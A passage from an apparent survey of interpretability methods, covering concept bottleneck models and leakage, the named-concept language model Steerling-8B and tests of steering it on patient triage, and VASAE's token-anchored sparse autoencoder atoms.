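An older approach names every unit in a layer. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic design, the concept bottleneck model, which Koh and co-workers introduced in 2020. A first network φ turns the input x into a list of concept activations c = φ(x), and a second network ψ predicts the answer from that list alone, y = ψ(c). People label each training example with the concepts it contains. One part of the loss compares c with those labels, and another compares y with the correct answer.

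Each unit is one coordinate of c, so the designer chooses both its direction and its intended meaning. This gives a person more control than an unlabelled dictionary does. In a model that reads X-rays, for example, if the unit for "fracture" is active by mistake, a doctor can set it to zero and see how the diagnosis changes.

Using a bottleneck requires labelling the concepts and often reduces accuracy. *CLMN* (2025) attributes the lower accuracy to information in the input that the bottleneck fails to pass on. If the answer depends on something nobody labelled, the second network has no legitimate way to receive it.

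### Leakage

Even with this restriction, a named unit can learn to encode extra information during training. This is called leakage, and Madsen and colleagues illustrate it with a unit for "sports" that also carries information about gender.

A small calculation shows why training would favour this. Suppose a model has to predict whether the next word in a match report is "he" or "she". Half the reports are about women's matches, and no unit is labelled for gender. The "sports" unit has an activation a between 0 and 1, and its concept loss on a sports text is −ln a.

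| | Activation, women's matches | Activation, men's matches | Average concept loss | Pronoun loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leakage | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Leakage | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.06 | About 0 | 0.06 |

When there is leakage, a later neuron can compute ReLU(a − 0.9), which is positive only for women's matches, and a large weight can turn that small signal into a confident prediction. The concept labels barely discourage this, because the unit is still right every time if we count any activation above 0.5 as "sports". But someone who turned the unit down slightly to make a text less about sports would also change "she" to "he".

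Madsen and colleagues point out that a calculation of how much the unit contributes to the output can be exactly right even when leakage makes "sports" an incomplete description of what the unit carries. Fraser and Wielopolski cite related 2021 work in which Margeloiu and co-workers found that the units of concept bottleneck models may not correspond to meaningful features of the input.

There are several proposed remedies:

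- **Use the true labels during training.** Koh and co-workers trained the second network on the labels instead of the first network's predictions. If it only ever receives 0 or 1, it has no chance to learn that 0.90 and 0.99 mean different things. The drawback is that it has to work with imperfect predictions once training is over.
- **Add unnamed units.** These give gender somewhere else to go, so training has less reason to hide it under "sports". But the designer then has to interpret the unnamed units as well.
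- **Penalise overlap.** A further loss term discourages correlation between the named and unnamed parts.

The effect of the last remedy depends on which part the penalty updates. In the version that Madsen and colleagues use, it updates only the unnamed part. If "sports" already encodes gender, the penalty pushes the unnamed units to stop encoding it but does not remove it from "sports".

### Language models with named units

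Early concept bottlenecks for language covered narrow tasks. Madsen and colleagues cite 2025 work by Sun and co-workers, whose concepts for sorting news articles included world, sport, business and technology. The Madsen group's own model, Steerling-8B, is much broader in scope. Built by the company Guide Labs, it has about 8 billion weights, and an automated system labelled its training text with more than 33,000 concepts.

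Steerling's bottleneck sits between the last transformer layer and the output table. It splits the activation vector h into three parts,

h = k + u + ε,

where k is a weighted sum of the directions of named concepts, u is a similar sum for about three times as many unnamed ones, and ε is whatever remains. The output table is linear, so the score of each possible next word splits exactly into contributions from the individual concepts and the remainder.

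The labels apply to passages instead of single tokens, so the model combines its predictions within each passage. If it gives a concept a probability of pₜ at token t, the probability that the concept occurs somewhere in the passage is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Two tokens at 0.5 therefore give 0.75. This lets the model learn during training which tokens express the concept, but it also means the labels only loosely determine when an atom fires.

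In Steerling, the designers chose what each named atom means and its direction was learned in training, which is almost the reverse of the ParityTransformer. Random fixed directions would probably work badly here because only a linear readout follows the bottleneck, whereas learned directions can point towards the words that express a concept. Madsen and colleagues had a language model rate how well each concept's name matches the words its direction promotes, and the average rating was 3.77 on a scale from 1 to 5.

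They also report that concepts account for 88 percent of the size of Steerling's output scores, but this figure combines named and unnamed concepts, so it doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour the names explain. If named concepts contributed 1 to a score, unnamed concepts 7 and the remainder 1, the measure would be 89 percent, though named concepts supplied only 11 percent. Removing the remainder would have raised the figure to 100 percent, but Madsen and colleagues kept the remainder because the model did clearly worse without it.

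Keeping the named and unnamed concepts apart was difficult over a long training run. Steerling received the true labels every time at first and about half the time later. In the last third of pretraining, the correlation between the named and unnamed parts rose sharply. Madsen and colleagues attribute this partly to the model's growing reliance on its own predictions and partly to a schedule that by then hid most of the input words. The effect had not appeared in their small trial runs. A late version of the model also didn't respond reliably when they tried to steer it through its concepts.

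Steerling came within about 10 percent of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Named units evidently don't prevent a language model from being useful. But the model could also use the unnamed concepts and the remainder, so it never had to express everything through the named ones.

### Testing whether the names give control

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested Steerling on descriptions of patients, some of whom needed urgent care. In the part of the test written by physicians, the model missed 85 dangerous cases and caught 47. They then picked the 20 concepts most closely associated with each kind of danger and set their activations to various values. Oddly, the setting they rate best switched these concepts off. It corrected 17 of the 85 misses but made 25 of the 47 correct answers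 wrong. Doing the same to random concepts corrected 26 misses and made 29 correct answers wrong, and the difference between the two sets of results was not statistically significant.

These numbers may have little to do with the concepts. Before the edits, the model caught 36 percent of the dangerous cases, and Basu and colleagues generated those answers by random sampling. Redrawing every answer at the same success rate would have turned about 30 misses into correct answers and about 30 correct answers into misses, close to the result for random concepts. So the test is good evidence that these edits gave no useful control, but weak evidence about whether the units represent the concepts they are named after.

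Basu and colleagues suggest that the concepts had too little influence, since 99.92 percent of the activations were below 0.01. They also overwrote activations only at the bottleneck, whereas Madsen and colleagues steer by adding a concept's direction at many layers.

Madsen and colleagues also ran into a version of the cyan problem. Subtracting the direction for "academic and commercial publishing" made publishing words less likely, but it also raised the scores of words on the opposite side, such as "problem" and "breakpoints". They solved this by changing only the scores of words that the concept makes more likely. Like the suppression of red, this protects whatever lies at the other end of the direction, but the same direction still represents both the concept and the words opposite it.

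### Names from the nearest token

Labelling text is expensive, and a language model already has thousands of named directions in its input table. VASAE, a kind of sparse autoencoder, uses these to name atoms after the language model has finished training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VASAE*, add a term to the usual reconstruction loss that pulls each atom towards the closest token vector:

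−λ · (average over atoms of the largest cosine with any token vector).

Each atom then takes the name of its nearest token. The atoms can still move during training, so their nearest tokens, and therefore their names, may change.

This hardly affected reconstruction. In GPT-2 small, VASAE and an ordinary SAE both explained 96.5 percent of the variance on average. In every layer except the last, 89 to 94 percent of VASAE's atoms had a cosine of at least 0.8 with a token vector, while no atom of the ordinary SAE did. In Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model, the pull had to be 50 times stronger. It then aligned 92.8 percent of the atoms in the first layer but worked poorly in the last, where activations are less related to the input token.

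The high percentages could be much lower among atoms in regular use, because Zhang and colleagues count every atom in the dictionary. Each dictionary has as many atoms as the model has tokens, 50,257 for GPT-2 small, and only 32 are active at a time. An atom that never fires can move all the way to a token vector without affecting reconstruction.

Zhang and colleagues also tried using the token vectors themselves as a fixed dictionary, but the reconstructions were worse than a constant vector. Explained variance was −43 percent for GPT-2 small and −2 percent for Llama. The design may be partly responsible, since the formula for this version omits the constant that the other SAEs add. But as with random decoders, the language model had already finished training and couldn't adapt to the directions.

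In VASAE, even a well-aligned atom's name is provisional, because the anchor depends on the atom's direction and not on which texts activate it. An atom close to the vector for "Street" could fire on addresses, on any word after "Baker", or on something unrelated. Zhang and colleagues describe the names as a starting point for inspection, not as explanations. In Sparse Concept Anchoring and Steerling, by contrast, labels tie each name to examples of the concept, so a researcher can at least check whether the atom fires on new examples.
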